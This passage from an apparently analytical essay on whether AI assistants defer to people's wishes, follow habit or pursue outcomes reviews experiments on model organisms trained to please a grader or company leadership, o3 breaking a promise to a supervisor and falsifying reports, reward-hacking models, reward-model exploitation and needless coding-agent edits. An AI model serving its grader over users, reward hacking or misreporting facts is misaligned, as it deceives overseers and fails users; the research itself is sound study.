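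The model made most of the harmless errors, such as one about the role of lipoic acid in the body, more often when told that it was Qwen3, as a predictor would. The effect was smaller when the mistake could hurt someone, as with the false belief that nickel carbonyl, a poison that can form at room temperature, forms only above 200 degrees. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not adopt it.

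In another test, they taught the model facts from 2025 and also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge stopped in October 2024. The model declined to answer questions about those facts 5% of the time when told it was Qwen3, compared with 2% when told it was Claude and 17% when asked to roleplay Qwen3 as well as it could.

The researchers took this as a mostly negative result. The model behaved a little like a predictor, but they thought it was better described as simply being Qwen3. Even the small effect could instead have arisen because the model treated "you are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate what the documents describe.

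Suppose B had read that its character wrongly thinks foxgloves are safe to eat. If B only predicted the character, it would let Mara's toddler chew on one. If B acted on the character's concern for the child using everything the network knew, it would step in. The Qwen3 results give some support to the second possibility, which makes it harder to dismiss an assistant's concern as belonging only to a character. But they come from one model answering questions, and training against harmful answers could explain the difference without any concern for the user.

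### Differences of degree

Akam and colleagues accept that model-free and model-based methods lie on a spectrum, but they still think it matters whether a system predicts where its chosen action will lead. This seems right, because a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, like the one between men who are bald and men who aren't.

The contrast also doesn't need two separable parts. Evans's condition, that a state should work together with many beliefs, can be met to a greater or lesser degree. One could score B by how many of its beliefs about soil, weather and bulbs make a sensible difference to what it does for Mara. The B that reads its values from a table would score zero, and a perfect planner would use every relevant belief. A real network probably falls in between, and it may score higher on flower beds than on orders from the nursery.

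We can learn a good deal from a score like this about when B will let Mara down, though it doesn't show where habit ends and caring begins. If B takes account of the soil but not of the time that bulbs need, it will drain the wet bed and plant the tulips carefully, but they will bloom a month after Mara's sister has gone home.

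## What experiments that change a model's beliefs have shown

The best-developed experiments on language models vary only the model's beliefs about what someone wants, although beliefs about soil, bulbs and dates could be varied too. Højmark and colleagues, whose work inspired the garden's belief-tracking test, carried out the largest set. They were looking for models that serve their *grader*, the process that scores a model's outputs, at the expense of users and developers. To check their method, they also trained three models to please one particular party each, and these are the closest real counterparts of System B.

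### Measuring whose wishes win

Højmark and colleagues use the word *authority* for any party whose preferences might govern a model's behavior. The four they chose were the grader, the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. EU law was a control, because a model writing code has little reason to think about it.

The authorities supposedly disagreed about programming style: whether to build a list in a single line (a comprehension) or with a step-by-step loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. Neither option is more correct than the other, so a model has little reason to switch styles except that somebody wants it to. For each authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 invented memos, articles and textbook passages. These described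 what the authority wanted but never showed an AI complying, because a model trained on examples of compliance might just imitate them.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take less work, but a capable model may suspect a trick. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, it favored the grader by 19 percentage points in one comparison and 40 in another. After they added a one-line label that encouraged it to think about the task's purpose, it leaned slightly against the grader in both.

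The main measure compares two copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs. Let *G* and *D* be two authorities and *f* a feature of the model's output, and let *R* be the rate at which *f* appears:

Rate gap = *R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants the opposite) − *R*(*G* wants the opposite, *D* wants *f*)

In the garden example, *G* could be Mara, *D* her neighbor, and *f* planting tulips. Suppose each copy of the assistant plants 98 beds. The copy that believes Mara wants tulips and the neighbor wants roses plants tulips in 89 beds, and the copy with the reverse beliefs plants them in 19. The gap is 70/98, or about 71 percentage points in Mara's favor. It would be near zero if the assistant ignored both women, and negative if it served the neighbor.

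A rate gap can hide a strong preference, because a model that already uses double quotes 97% of the time can't increase its use by more than three points. Most of the results therefore use log-odds. The odds of a rate *R* are *R*/(1 − *R*), and logit *R* is their natural logarithm:

Log-odds gap = logit *R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants the opposite) − logit *R*(*G* wants the opposite, *D* wants *f*)

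To avoid infinite log-odds when a feature appears always or never, the researchers estimate each rate as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of outputs with the feature and *n* is the total number of outputs. The two copies of the assistant then have rates of 90/100 and 20/100, which give odds of 9 and 0.25. The log-odds gap is ln 9 − ln 0.25, or about 3.6, so the odds of tulips are 36 times as high when Mara is the one who wants them.

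### Three models trained to please

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known trait so they can check a test for that trait. Højmark and colleagues built theirs from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

The researchers first gave the model tasks such as writing code or a report, along with files in which users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership asked for incompatible things. One might want a program to reject bad input, while another wanted it to skip bad input silently. The researchers told the model which authority to satisfy and kept only the attempts in which it did so. They then deleted that instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning, leaving its actions unchanged, so that it no longer mentioned an order to please the authority and instead presented pleasing it as something the model wanted for its own sake. They trained gpt-oss-120b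 to imitate the edited attempts, using between 6,600 and about 7,000 for each organism.

When the researchers asked the organisms whom they optimized for, the grader organism named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership organism named leadership 94%, and the user organism named users 82%. On new tasks like those in training, each sided with its own authority in about 70% of 54 trials.

All three organisms then passed the belief-tracking test on short programming exercises. When the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the grader organism's gap was 81 points in the grader's favor. The style preferences had played no part in earlier training, so the organisms were extending their deference to wishes they learned about only afterward. A stored list of wishes and responses couldn't produce this behavior, but a simple rule could, such as using whatever style the authority prefers.

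The user organism did worse on the three other sets of coding tasks, where on average it leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and tended to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, so the training had to overcome both tendencies. This explanation is awkward because the organism was meant to supply a known right answer, but it is credible because the training did move the gap toward users on all four sets of tasks.

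This exception matters for B because the user organism is the one most like B. But even that organism learned about the tastes of a worldwide community of developers, which is rather different from learning what Mara wants.

### What a pass establishes

Højmark and colleagues concede that the organisms' training "likely instills surface-level patterns rather than deep preferences". They mention this because a shallow tendency may be easier to detect than a deep one. But if a surface pattern is enough to pass the test, passing is poor evidence of anything deeper, such as caring. The test can show whose wishes govern a model's behavior, but not whether they do so through habit, planning or concern.

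A model can pass the test without any training in deference. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues gave versions of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, a prompt saying that their only objective was to satisfy one authority and stating what each authority preferred. The gaps were mostly 90 points or more. Few people would say that a line in a prompt had made o3 care about OpenAI's leadership, although an interpretationist might say that the character o3 played for the length of the conversation did care.

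The organisms' own explanations don't help much in judging whether they care about what people want. Before writing a function to replace the word "bad" with "good", the leadership organism reasoned that it wanted to produce "code that would make Sam Altman", OpenAI's chief executive, "proud". The researchers had trained it on rewritten reasoning of this kind, so its apparent devotion may only reflect that training.

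The rewriting may still have changed more than the organism's vocabulary. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training a model on the reason for a behavior can help the behavior generalize to new situations. If thoughts about pleasing leadership help an organism decide what to do in an unfamiliar case, they play part of the role that a dispositional theory gives to a desire. One could test this by training a second organism on the same actions without those thoughts and comparing how far each organism's deference extends to unfamiliar cases.

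The deference was also fragile. After the organisms had trained on the invented documents, the share of trials in which they sided with their own authority fell from about 70% to between 37% and 46%, though this was still roughly three times the share for either rival. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of unfinished work from the same project, explains that the training software stored both lessons in the same small set of added weights, so learning about coding styles could overwrite the tendency to please. The drop therefore tells us little about whether the organisms cared, since reading about coding styles wouldn't normally erase either a habit or an affection in a person.

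The organisms were also less coherent than the original model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, and that results from a damaged organism may not apply to other models. An organism that had lost some of its ability to plan might seem to act more out of habit than a better-made one would.

The coding preferences did not test whether the model organisms could plan for an authority's benefit. A developer who wants double quotes gets them as soon as the model types them. The wish is about the act itself, so a system that only complies can satisfy it as well as one that works out the consequences of its actions.

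### Inferring one party's wishes from another's

Højmark and colleagues first tried a simpler test that changed beliefs about one authority at a time. The style of each organism's code shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. If the leadership organism served only leadership, documents about EU law should have had little effect on its code.

The organisms' reasoning suggested why. After training on documents about an EU regulation that favored comprehensions, the leadership organism reasoned that OpenAI's leadership cared about complying with EU law and would therefore want comprehensions, so it wrote them. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. To avoid it, they switched to setting two authorities against each other, since an organism can't infer that leadership wants comprehensions if it has learned that leadership wants loops.

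Belief transfer spoiled the measurement, but it also seems to show that the organisms did more than react to statements about what their authority wanted. The leadership organism chose its style based on a belief about leadership that no document had taught it. Similarly, if B learned that Mara's sister was allergic to lilies, it might infer that Mara wouldn't want any in the house during the visit. A state that combines with other beliefs in this way partly meets Evans's condition.

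The inference may have been less intelligent than it looks. A newly learned preference might simply have spread from the model's representation of EU law to its representation of leadership. The model organisms had also learned to start by considering what their authority wanted, and the invented regulation may have been the only relevant thing they recalled.

Even if the organism's inference was good, it was only a conclusion about what leadership wanted. Both sides already agree that B can infer wishes but disagree about how B gets from the wish to the act. A fixed rule of doing whatever leadership wants would take the organism from its conclusion to the comprehensions, much as noticing rush hour sends Akam's commuter down a familiar road. So belief transfer is evidence against a habit that responds to particular words, but not against one that responds to beliefs about wishes.

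Another result looks more like habit. Højmark and colleagues taught the leadership organism that EU law preferred comprehensions and leadership preferred loops, then asked it factual questions about these preferences. It answered correctly 99% of the time about leadership but only 31% of the time about EU law. In 33% of its answers about EU law, it swapped the two preferences. In another 18%, it recalled both correctly, reasoned about what leadership would want it to emphasize, and answered "loops" anyway. A copy trained on the EU law documents without the leadership documents answered correctly every time, so the EU law documents weren't too hard to learn.

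Misreporting a regulation doesn't help a company's leaders get the code they want, and they would presumably prefer to know what the law requires. It is as if a visitor asked Mara's assistant which flowers the neighbor likes, and the assistant named Mara's favorites. People make similar slips out of habit, such as driving to the office on a day off.

The 33% could reflect ordinary confusion between two similar lessons, so the 18% is better evidence of habit. Even in the 18%, the organism might have been trying to serve leadership and misjudging how. Still, this result is more direct evidence than the 81-point gap of *how* an authority's wishes affect an organism's behavior, because here acting on the wish didn't serve the authority.

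### Models that nobody trained to defer

The main experiments used o3 at four stages of a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader more and more as training went on. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so o3 was not simply becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model could finish only by using a restricted tool, but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. One copy learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the log-odds gaps calculated from those rates.

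| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Rate gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before it trained on any documents, the late model had broken its promise close to 87% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report. These results come from a single training run, and the models may not have fully adopted the beliefs in the documents, but the difference between the early and late models is large.

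The late model is highly deferential by the standard of a belief-tracking test, but it defers to a grader. It broke its promise to the supervisor even when it had learned that the company's leadership demanded honesty. A model can therefore track one party's wishes closely while disregarding everyone else's.

It is also unclear whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, as Pascal follows the Bible because he fears hell. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that the results fit both possibilities, but that the first is more likely for current models. It suggests testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether the grader can affect the model's other goals. A model that wanted approval only as a means should stop seeking it from a grader it believes has no such power.

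Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that the AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both learned to *reward-hack*, meaning to earn high scores without doing the task as intended. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

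Rewarding success on programming tests seems to have made the model tend to satisfy the grader even in matters unrelated to cheating. Højmark and colleagues point out in their shorter account that a model could learn to cheat through one narrow trick, without representing a grader. But a narrow trick wouldn't explain why beliefs about the grader's taste in lists had so much more influence on the model's code.

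This is evidence against the view that reward can only strengthen the particular response it follows, but it is weaker evidence about deference to people. In this kind of training, knowing what the grader wants helps a model earn reward on every task, while knowing what a person such as Mara wants helps only when the score depends on it.

### Acting on preferences without practice

Samuel Marks led a 2025 study of deference to a *reward model*, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The team taught a language model that reward models had certain odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in every recipe, and trained it to exploit most of them. The language model then also exploited preferences it had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

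Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. Their documents described about fifty preferences. They set five aside and tried to remove every example involving those five from the next stage of training. In that stage, the model learned from pairs of answers to favor the one that exploited many of the supposed preferences over the one that exploited few. Afterward it exploited both the preferences it had practiced on and the five it had only read about.

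The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practiced preferences more often but the other five less often than before. They suspect that their filter had missed some examples in which the answer could have exploited one of the five but didn't, and that the model learned from these to ignore that preference. Training on pairs was less vulnerable to this problem because the model learned from the difference between two answers, and often neither answer used the missing preference.

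This matters for the models that learned to please an authority, since they also learned by imitation. Training the same deference with comparisons or rewards might make it cover more situations, or at least miss different ones.

The five untouched preferences are useful evidence because the model had beliefs about them but no practice in acting on them, so a collection of separately rewarded responses wouldn't cover them. However, the model might have learned to follow whatever preferences the documents described rather than whatever reward models prefer. The researchers tested this by putting a new preference in a news article within the prompt and attributing it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. The Llama organism acted on the preference only slightly more often when it was attributed to a reward model, and the difference could easily have been chance.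 In an organism built on Anthropic's Haiku model, the extra influence of attributing the preference to a reward model grew by 11 percentage points over training. So the Llama organism may have learned mainly to act on a familiar set of preferences, while the Haiku organism showed some sign of deferring to the reward model specifically.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the Llama organism with a tool that breaks a network's activity into recurring patterns. One pattern appeared both when the model processed the documents about reward models and when it added needless decimals, recommended films, encouraged people to vote, or quoted the population of a country. We would expect this if a single state produced many kinds of deference, as Evans's test requires. But in the original Llama the pattern also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers didn't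 report switching it off to see whether the behaviors stopped together.

### Narrow and broad deference

These studies don't compare organisms that differ only in the breadth of their training. Researchers would need that comparison to see what generality adds to deference, and it bears directly on B. Højmark and colleagues varied whom their organisms served, but gave all three the same range of tasks.

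In the garden example, one organism could learn to follow Mara's wishes about flowers alone, and another her wishes about flowers, watering, visitors and orders from the nursery. Both would train by the same method on the same number of examples, and then be tested on something new, such as her wishes about the garden shed. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* calls for organisms with a setting that researchers can adjust, so that they can predict the size of a change in a measurement as well as its direction. The number of subjects covered in training would be a natural choice for that setting.

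If only the broadly trained organism followed Mara's wishes about the shed, training on many subjects would have produced something that training on one did not. That might still be a broad rule of compliance, so the researchers would also have to check whether this organism made better use of its beliefs about soil and bulbs. The reward-hacking models suggest that the organism trained only on flowers might instead follow her wishes about the shed just as well. In that case, training might have strengthened a helpful character that the model had already learned in pretraining, and we would learn little about whether B cares from the number of subjects in its training.

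## Tests that change what an action would achieve

To test whether a system acts for the sake of a result, an experimenter has to reverse the belief-changing experiments by keeping the wish the same and changing what the action achieves. The simplest System B should then act as before, while System C should change its behavior.

### Wet soil by noon

Suppose Mara wants the soil in a garden bed to be wet by noon, when she plans to plant seedlings. She asks the assistant to hose it, as she did on every dry morning during its training. An experimenter could change what hosing achieves in two ways. In a *guaranteed-outcome test*, the assistant learns that a sprinkler will soak the bed at eleven whatever the assistant does. In a *changed-means test*, it learns that the hose has burst, but a hand pump it has never used will draw water from the well.

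| Situation | Cue-bound habit | Deference to wishes about acts | Pursuit of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hose can wet the soil | Hoses the bed | Hoses the bed | Hoses the bed |
| The sprinkler will wet the soil anyway | Hoses the bed | Hoses the bed, if it thinks Mara still wants this | Leaves the hose off |
| The hose has burst and the pump works | Turns on the hose | Tries the hose or stops, unless it thinks Mara wants it to pump | Uses the pump |

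Hosing needs to do some harm, such as drowning seedlings, because otherwise a system that pursues wet soil has no reason to stop. The assistant also has to believe what it learns about the sprinkler. If it doubted the timer, it would sensibly hose the bed to be safe.

A simple pair of scores measures how much the assistant's behavior depends on what its actions achieve:

Guaranteed-outcome score = (rate of hosing when only the hose can wet the soil) − (rate of hosing when the sprinkler will do it)

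Changed-means score = (rate of pumping when the hose has burst) − (rate of pumping when the hose works)

The numbers below are invented, and describe two imaginary systems over 100 mornings of each kind.

| Invented system | Hoses when needed | Hoses despite sprinkler | Guaranteed-outcome score | Pumps, hose burst | Pumps, hose works | Changed-means score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rote | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
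| Flexible | 94% | 12% | 82 points | 85% | 2% | 83 points |

A high guaranteed-outcome score would be weak evidence if sprinklers were common in training, because the assistant might have learned a rule to leave the hose off whenever a sprinkler is due. The pump is a better test because it is new to the assistant. A rule such as "if the usual tool fails, use something else that moves water" could still cover it, but a system with enough rules that general is already doing much of what C does.

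### Defining intention and agency

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the guaranteed-outcome test into a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

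Let π be what the agent does, π̂ something else it could have done, *U* the value of the result by the agent's own lights, and *Y* the outcome in question. The main condition is:

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π̂, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

Suppose the assistant values wet soil at 10 and hosing at −1. Hosing gives 10 − 1 = 9, and leaving the hose off normally gives 0. If the soil were sure to be wet anyway, leaving the hose off would give 10, so the assistant would no longer hose. This means it intended to wet the soil. Hosing also makes the path muddy. If the path were sure to be muddy anyway but the soil would stay dry without hosing, leaving the hose off would still give 0. The assistant would still hose, so the mud was a side effect.

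Sometimes an agent has several reasons for an action, and removing one isn't enough to change what it does. Ward and colleagues therefore let *Y* be a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would do. Suppose an assistant wants wet soil and also wants to carry out Mara's requests, and each is worth 10. With the sprinkler running, hosing gives 19 and leaving the hose off gives 10, so the assistant still hoses the bed, although the sprinkler would wet the soil anyway. An experimenter can't remove its other reason, because only the assistant's own hosing can make it true that the assistant did as she asked. A low guaranteed-outcome score therefore doesn't rule out concern for the result.

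*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently, which fits the changed-means test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate this with a mouse on a patch of ice. The mouse can set off left or right, but it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Setting off right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and setting off left finds it with probability 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slipped three times out of four, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that knew about the change and still wanted cheese would set off left instead.

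The mouse has to know that the ice has changed, and this requirement is a problem for trained networks. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat a network trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce different behavior in a different world, but the finished network generally won't adapt, because its weights are frozen.

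Taken strictly, this would mean that neither B nor C is an agent. But a frozen language model can still adapt to its context, the text it is given during a task. Ward and colleagues rely on this when they apply their definition to GPT-4. Schulz and Scheuber cite a choice task in which GPT-3 behaved as if it was planning with a model of what its actions led to. An experimenter should therefore tell the assistant that the hose has burst, or let it find out by trying the tap. Retraining it to use the pump would show only that the training process can adapt.

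### When the wish disappears with the need

Ward and colleagues tried the guaranteed-outcome test on GPT-4. A user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 advised them to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

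A general disposition to defer would produce the same change. Someone who is already waiting for an ambulance doesn't want to be told to call one. In the garden, Mara wanted the assistant to hose the bed because she wanted wet soil. Once the sprinkler is running, hosing is no longer useful and she presumably no longer wants it, so a system that does whatever she seems to want will stop too. The experimenter meant to keep her wishes fixed, but the test changed what she wanted the assistant to do, and only her wish for wet soil stayed the same.

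Announcing a guarantee can also change behavior for unrelated reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A naive reading would be that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives and stopped because the user already knew how. A control helps separate such explanations. When Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana", it stopped trying if the user said "banana" but kept trying if the user said "apple". In the garden example, the control would be to tell the assistant that a sprinkler is about to water a different bed.

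Deference and concern for the outcome both predict stopping, so we can learn more from a system that fails to stop. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a guaranteed-outcome test on real software. They fixed the bugs described in 200 reports, then gave each report to an AI coding agent. The right response was to leave the program alone, apart from any changes to tests or documentation. Across five models, the agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

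We can calculate a rough guaranteed-outcome score from the reported numbers. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 72% of the bugs that were still there, so it must have edited the code at least that often. It edited the code 35% of the time when the bug was gone. The difference gives a score of at least 37 points, which is well above zero but far below what we would expect from an agent that only wanted working software.

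Agents made some of the needless edits because they didn't know the bug was gone. But when Gloaguen and colleagues told Sonnet to reproduce the bug before fixing it, Sonnet recognized that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs and left the code alone in only 66%. When they also told it to report a missing bug and change nothing, it left the code alone in 81% of runs, although it recognized that the bug was gone about as often as before. They conclude that the agent's beliefs about what counted as success mattered more than its ability to notice that the work was done.

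The agent seems to have deferred to a wish about the act. It had read a report that seemed to call for a repair, and it made repairs until someone made clear that doing nothing was acceptable. But a developer who knew the bug was gone wouldn't want the edit, so the agent wasn't doing what its user would want on reflection. It might have thought the user would appreciate extra protection against similar bugs.

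The new instruction also had a drawback. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents 150 programs that a weaker model had tried and failed to repair. Sonnet left 71% of these alone when it had only the bug report, and 81% when it also had permission to do nothing. So part of the instruction's effect was to make Sonnet more willing to do nothing, whether or not the bug remained. Sonnet edited these broken programs slightly less often than the repaired ones. The bugs were harder, and it may have mistaken partial repairs for complete ones. Still, a good test of concern for outcomes needs to include cases where stopping is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

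### When Mara is mistaken

A test can preserve Mara's wish about the act by keeping her from learning that the act is unnecessary. Suppose she believes the sprinkler is broken, asks the assistant to hose the bed, and boards a train with no phone signal. The assistant then learns that a repairer has fixed the sprinkler and that it will run at eleven. Hosing the bed as well would drown the seedlings. Mara doesn't know about the repair, so she still wants the assistant to hose the bed. She also still wants healthy seedlings in wet soil, which now requires the assistant not to hose the bed.

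The test also includes the opposite mistake. If Mara thinks the sprinkler works when it has broken, she will ask for nothing, and the soil will stay dry unless the assistant acts on its own. Using both cases keeps a system from doing well merely through a general tendency to act or to do nothing.

| Situation | Does what Mara asked | Does what she would ask if informed | Pursues wet soil and healthy seedlings |
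|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the sprinkler is broken, but it works | Hoses the bed | Leaves the hose off | Leaves the hose off |
| She thinks the sprinkler works, but it is broken | Does nothing | Hoses the bed | Hoses the bed |

If the assistant could reach Mara, it would be sensible to tell her about the sprinkler, but her wish would then change and the test would be over. An experimenter has to either prevent the assistant from contacting her or treat its message as a result. The message would be informative because a system that only carried out requests would have no reason to send one unless its training had rewarded such reports.

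A helpful assistant shouldn't respond to every false belief a person has, because some make no difference to what the person wants. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a household task in which David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent until his mistake stops him from finding the apple, and then fetch it from the refrigerator. This is a useful control because a robot that had only learned to correct people would speak up too early.

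Real users often make requests that rest on mistakes. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, examined records of people working with coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognized the problem and adapted to it in only 19.1% of those cases. In an illustrative example, a user sees an error message about a missing piece of software and asks the agent to reinstall it. The software is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. Reinstalling it would do what the user asked but leave the error in place.

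Ruan and colleagues then built 390 test cases around mistakes like this and had another model score the solutions. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to help the user, its solutions averaged 24 points. When they told it to first infer what the user believed and then use that inference, the average rose to 37. Telling it to reason step by step raised the average only to 26. So the model could infer more about the user's mistake than it normally used.

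These results seem to count against the idea that the models pursue what their users are trying to achieve, but the models often had little information. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given ten turns of earlier conversation as well as the instruction to consider the user's beliefs, its average reached 68. The improvement from the instruction is also consistent with either view. A system that cares about the user's goal might have needed a reminder to look for mistakes, but a system that defers to wishes about acts would also consider the user's beliefs when asked.

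Even a model that did perfectly on such cases might only be deferring to what Mara would want if she knew what it knew. If Mara had that knowledge, reasoned well and had no other preference between the acts, she would ask for whichever act is most likely to bring about the result she wants, and C chooses the same act. Changing any fact about the sprinkler, the hose or the pump affects both choices in the same way.

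To know what an informed Mara would ask for, however, a system has to work out which act would give her healthy seedlings. A version of B that passes the false-belief tests in unfamiliar situations must therefore do something like C's calculation, even if it does so while imagining her reaction. It can't be the rule that chooses an act from her current wish alone. It is still disputed whether it does this calculation because it wants her to have healthy seedlings or because it wants to do what an informed version of her would ask.

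The more we idealize Mara's wishes, the fewer cases remain in which deferring to them differs from pursuing what she is after. Mara might choose badly even with all the facts, perhaps because she is poor at judging how much water seedlings need. A system that defers to her informed wish would then overwater the bed. But the system could just as well defer to what she would want if she also reasoned perfectly, and Christiano already allowed "what the operator wants" to stand for some idealization of a person's wishes.

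### What new information can't devalue

Devaluation works on anything a system wants for the sake of something else. The assistant wants to turn on the hose to wet the soil, wants the soil wet so that the seedlings live, and wants the seedlings to live because Mara wants flowers. If it learns that slugs have eaten all the seedlings, wetting the soil becomes pointless, and if it learns that Mara has decided to pave the garden, so does keeping the seedlings alive. At each step, an experimenter can check whether the assistant stops pursuing what no longer helps.

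The method stops working at the top of the chain. If C wants Mara to get what she wants as an end in itself, no fact about the world can show that this goal has become useless. C will keep pursuing it whatever it learns, just as an overtrained rat keeps pressing for food that it now dislikes. The two results look alike if we record only that the behaviour continued after we changed everything we could, though C would have changed its methods many times along the way.

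Making the rats ill changed what they wanted, rather than teaching them that their food no longer served some other purpose. Doing the same to C would mean retraining it until it no longer favored Mara's satisfaction. If it then stopped helping her, we still couldn't tell whether we had removed a concern or a habit. We also have no sure way to tell a final concern from a means whose purpose nobody has discovered. If Pascal follows the Bible to avoid hell, an experimenter who hasn't thought to ask about hell could mistake his obedience for a final concern.

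Devaluing a means to a goal can still reveal whether an agent pursues that means out of habit. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. In one version, the overall goal was to reduce emissions, but the agent first had to maximize profit until the firm's assets reached a certain size. After that, profit had served its purpose, so the agents should have started buying shares in cleaner companies and selling those in profitable but dirty ones.

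All four models had more trouble switching after they had spent longer pursuing profit, although some did much better than others. In this they resembled overtrained rats, even though nobody had changed their weights. A context with a long record of buying dirty shares seems to have been enough, and Arike and colleagues link this to the models' growing tendency to continue patterns as the context gets longer. The agents had instructions to switch, so those that didn't weren't deferring well either. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may do better.

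Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler case in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid drawn in text, moving one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first, it reached the goal every time. They then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it.

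Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with making progress in games. If so, this habit rarely kept the model from the goal, which it still reached in 98.9% of the runs with a useless key. In other grids, two equally good routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67% of the time. This shows a preference for keys but not a failure to pursue the goal, because the route with the key was just as good. A real assistant may likewise pursue what Mara wants in most respects while keeping a few habits that don't help her.

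The researchers also looked for beliefs inside the network, which could help distinguish ignorance from indifference. They trained small networks called probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry but usually put the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed one. The model may have made many of its mistakes because it was pursuing the goal sensibly but with wrong beliefs about the grid.

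This is suggestive, but the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87%. A wrong move also has a fair chance of being right on a different map, because there are only four directions and often more than one is good. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The probes may therefore have read information in a form the model wasn't using.

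In both versions of the experiment, the model had been told to find the goal square, so neither version separated the goal from someone's wish. To apply the method to deference, a researcher could train one probe for what the assistant thinks Mara wants and another for whether it expects the soil to be wet. If the assistant hosed the bed while representing the soil as certain to be wet, ignorance would be a poor explanation, and habit or deference to a request would be more likely.

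### How hard a model tries

Switching off a hose is a yes-or-no matter, but most of the things people want from an assistant can go better or worse. A system that only carries out requests might do them adequately and stop, while one that wants the result would put its abilities to use. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

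Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. Suppose towers built from randomly picked blocks averaged 15 centimeters, and the model could reach 18 by measuring as well as it could, but actually reached 17. Its goal-directedness would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model could still score 1 if it performed as well as it could.

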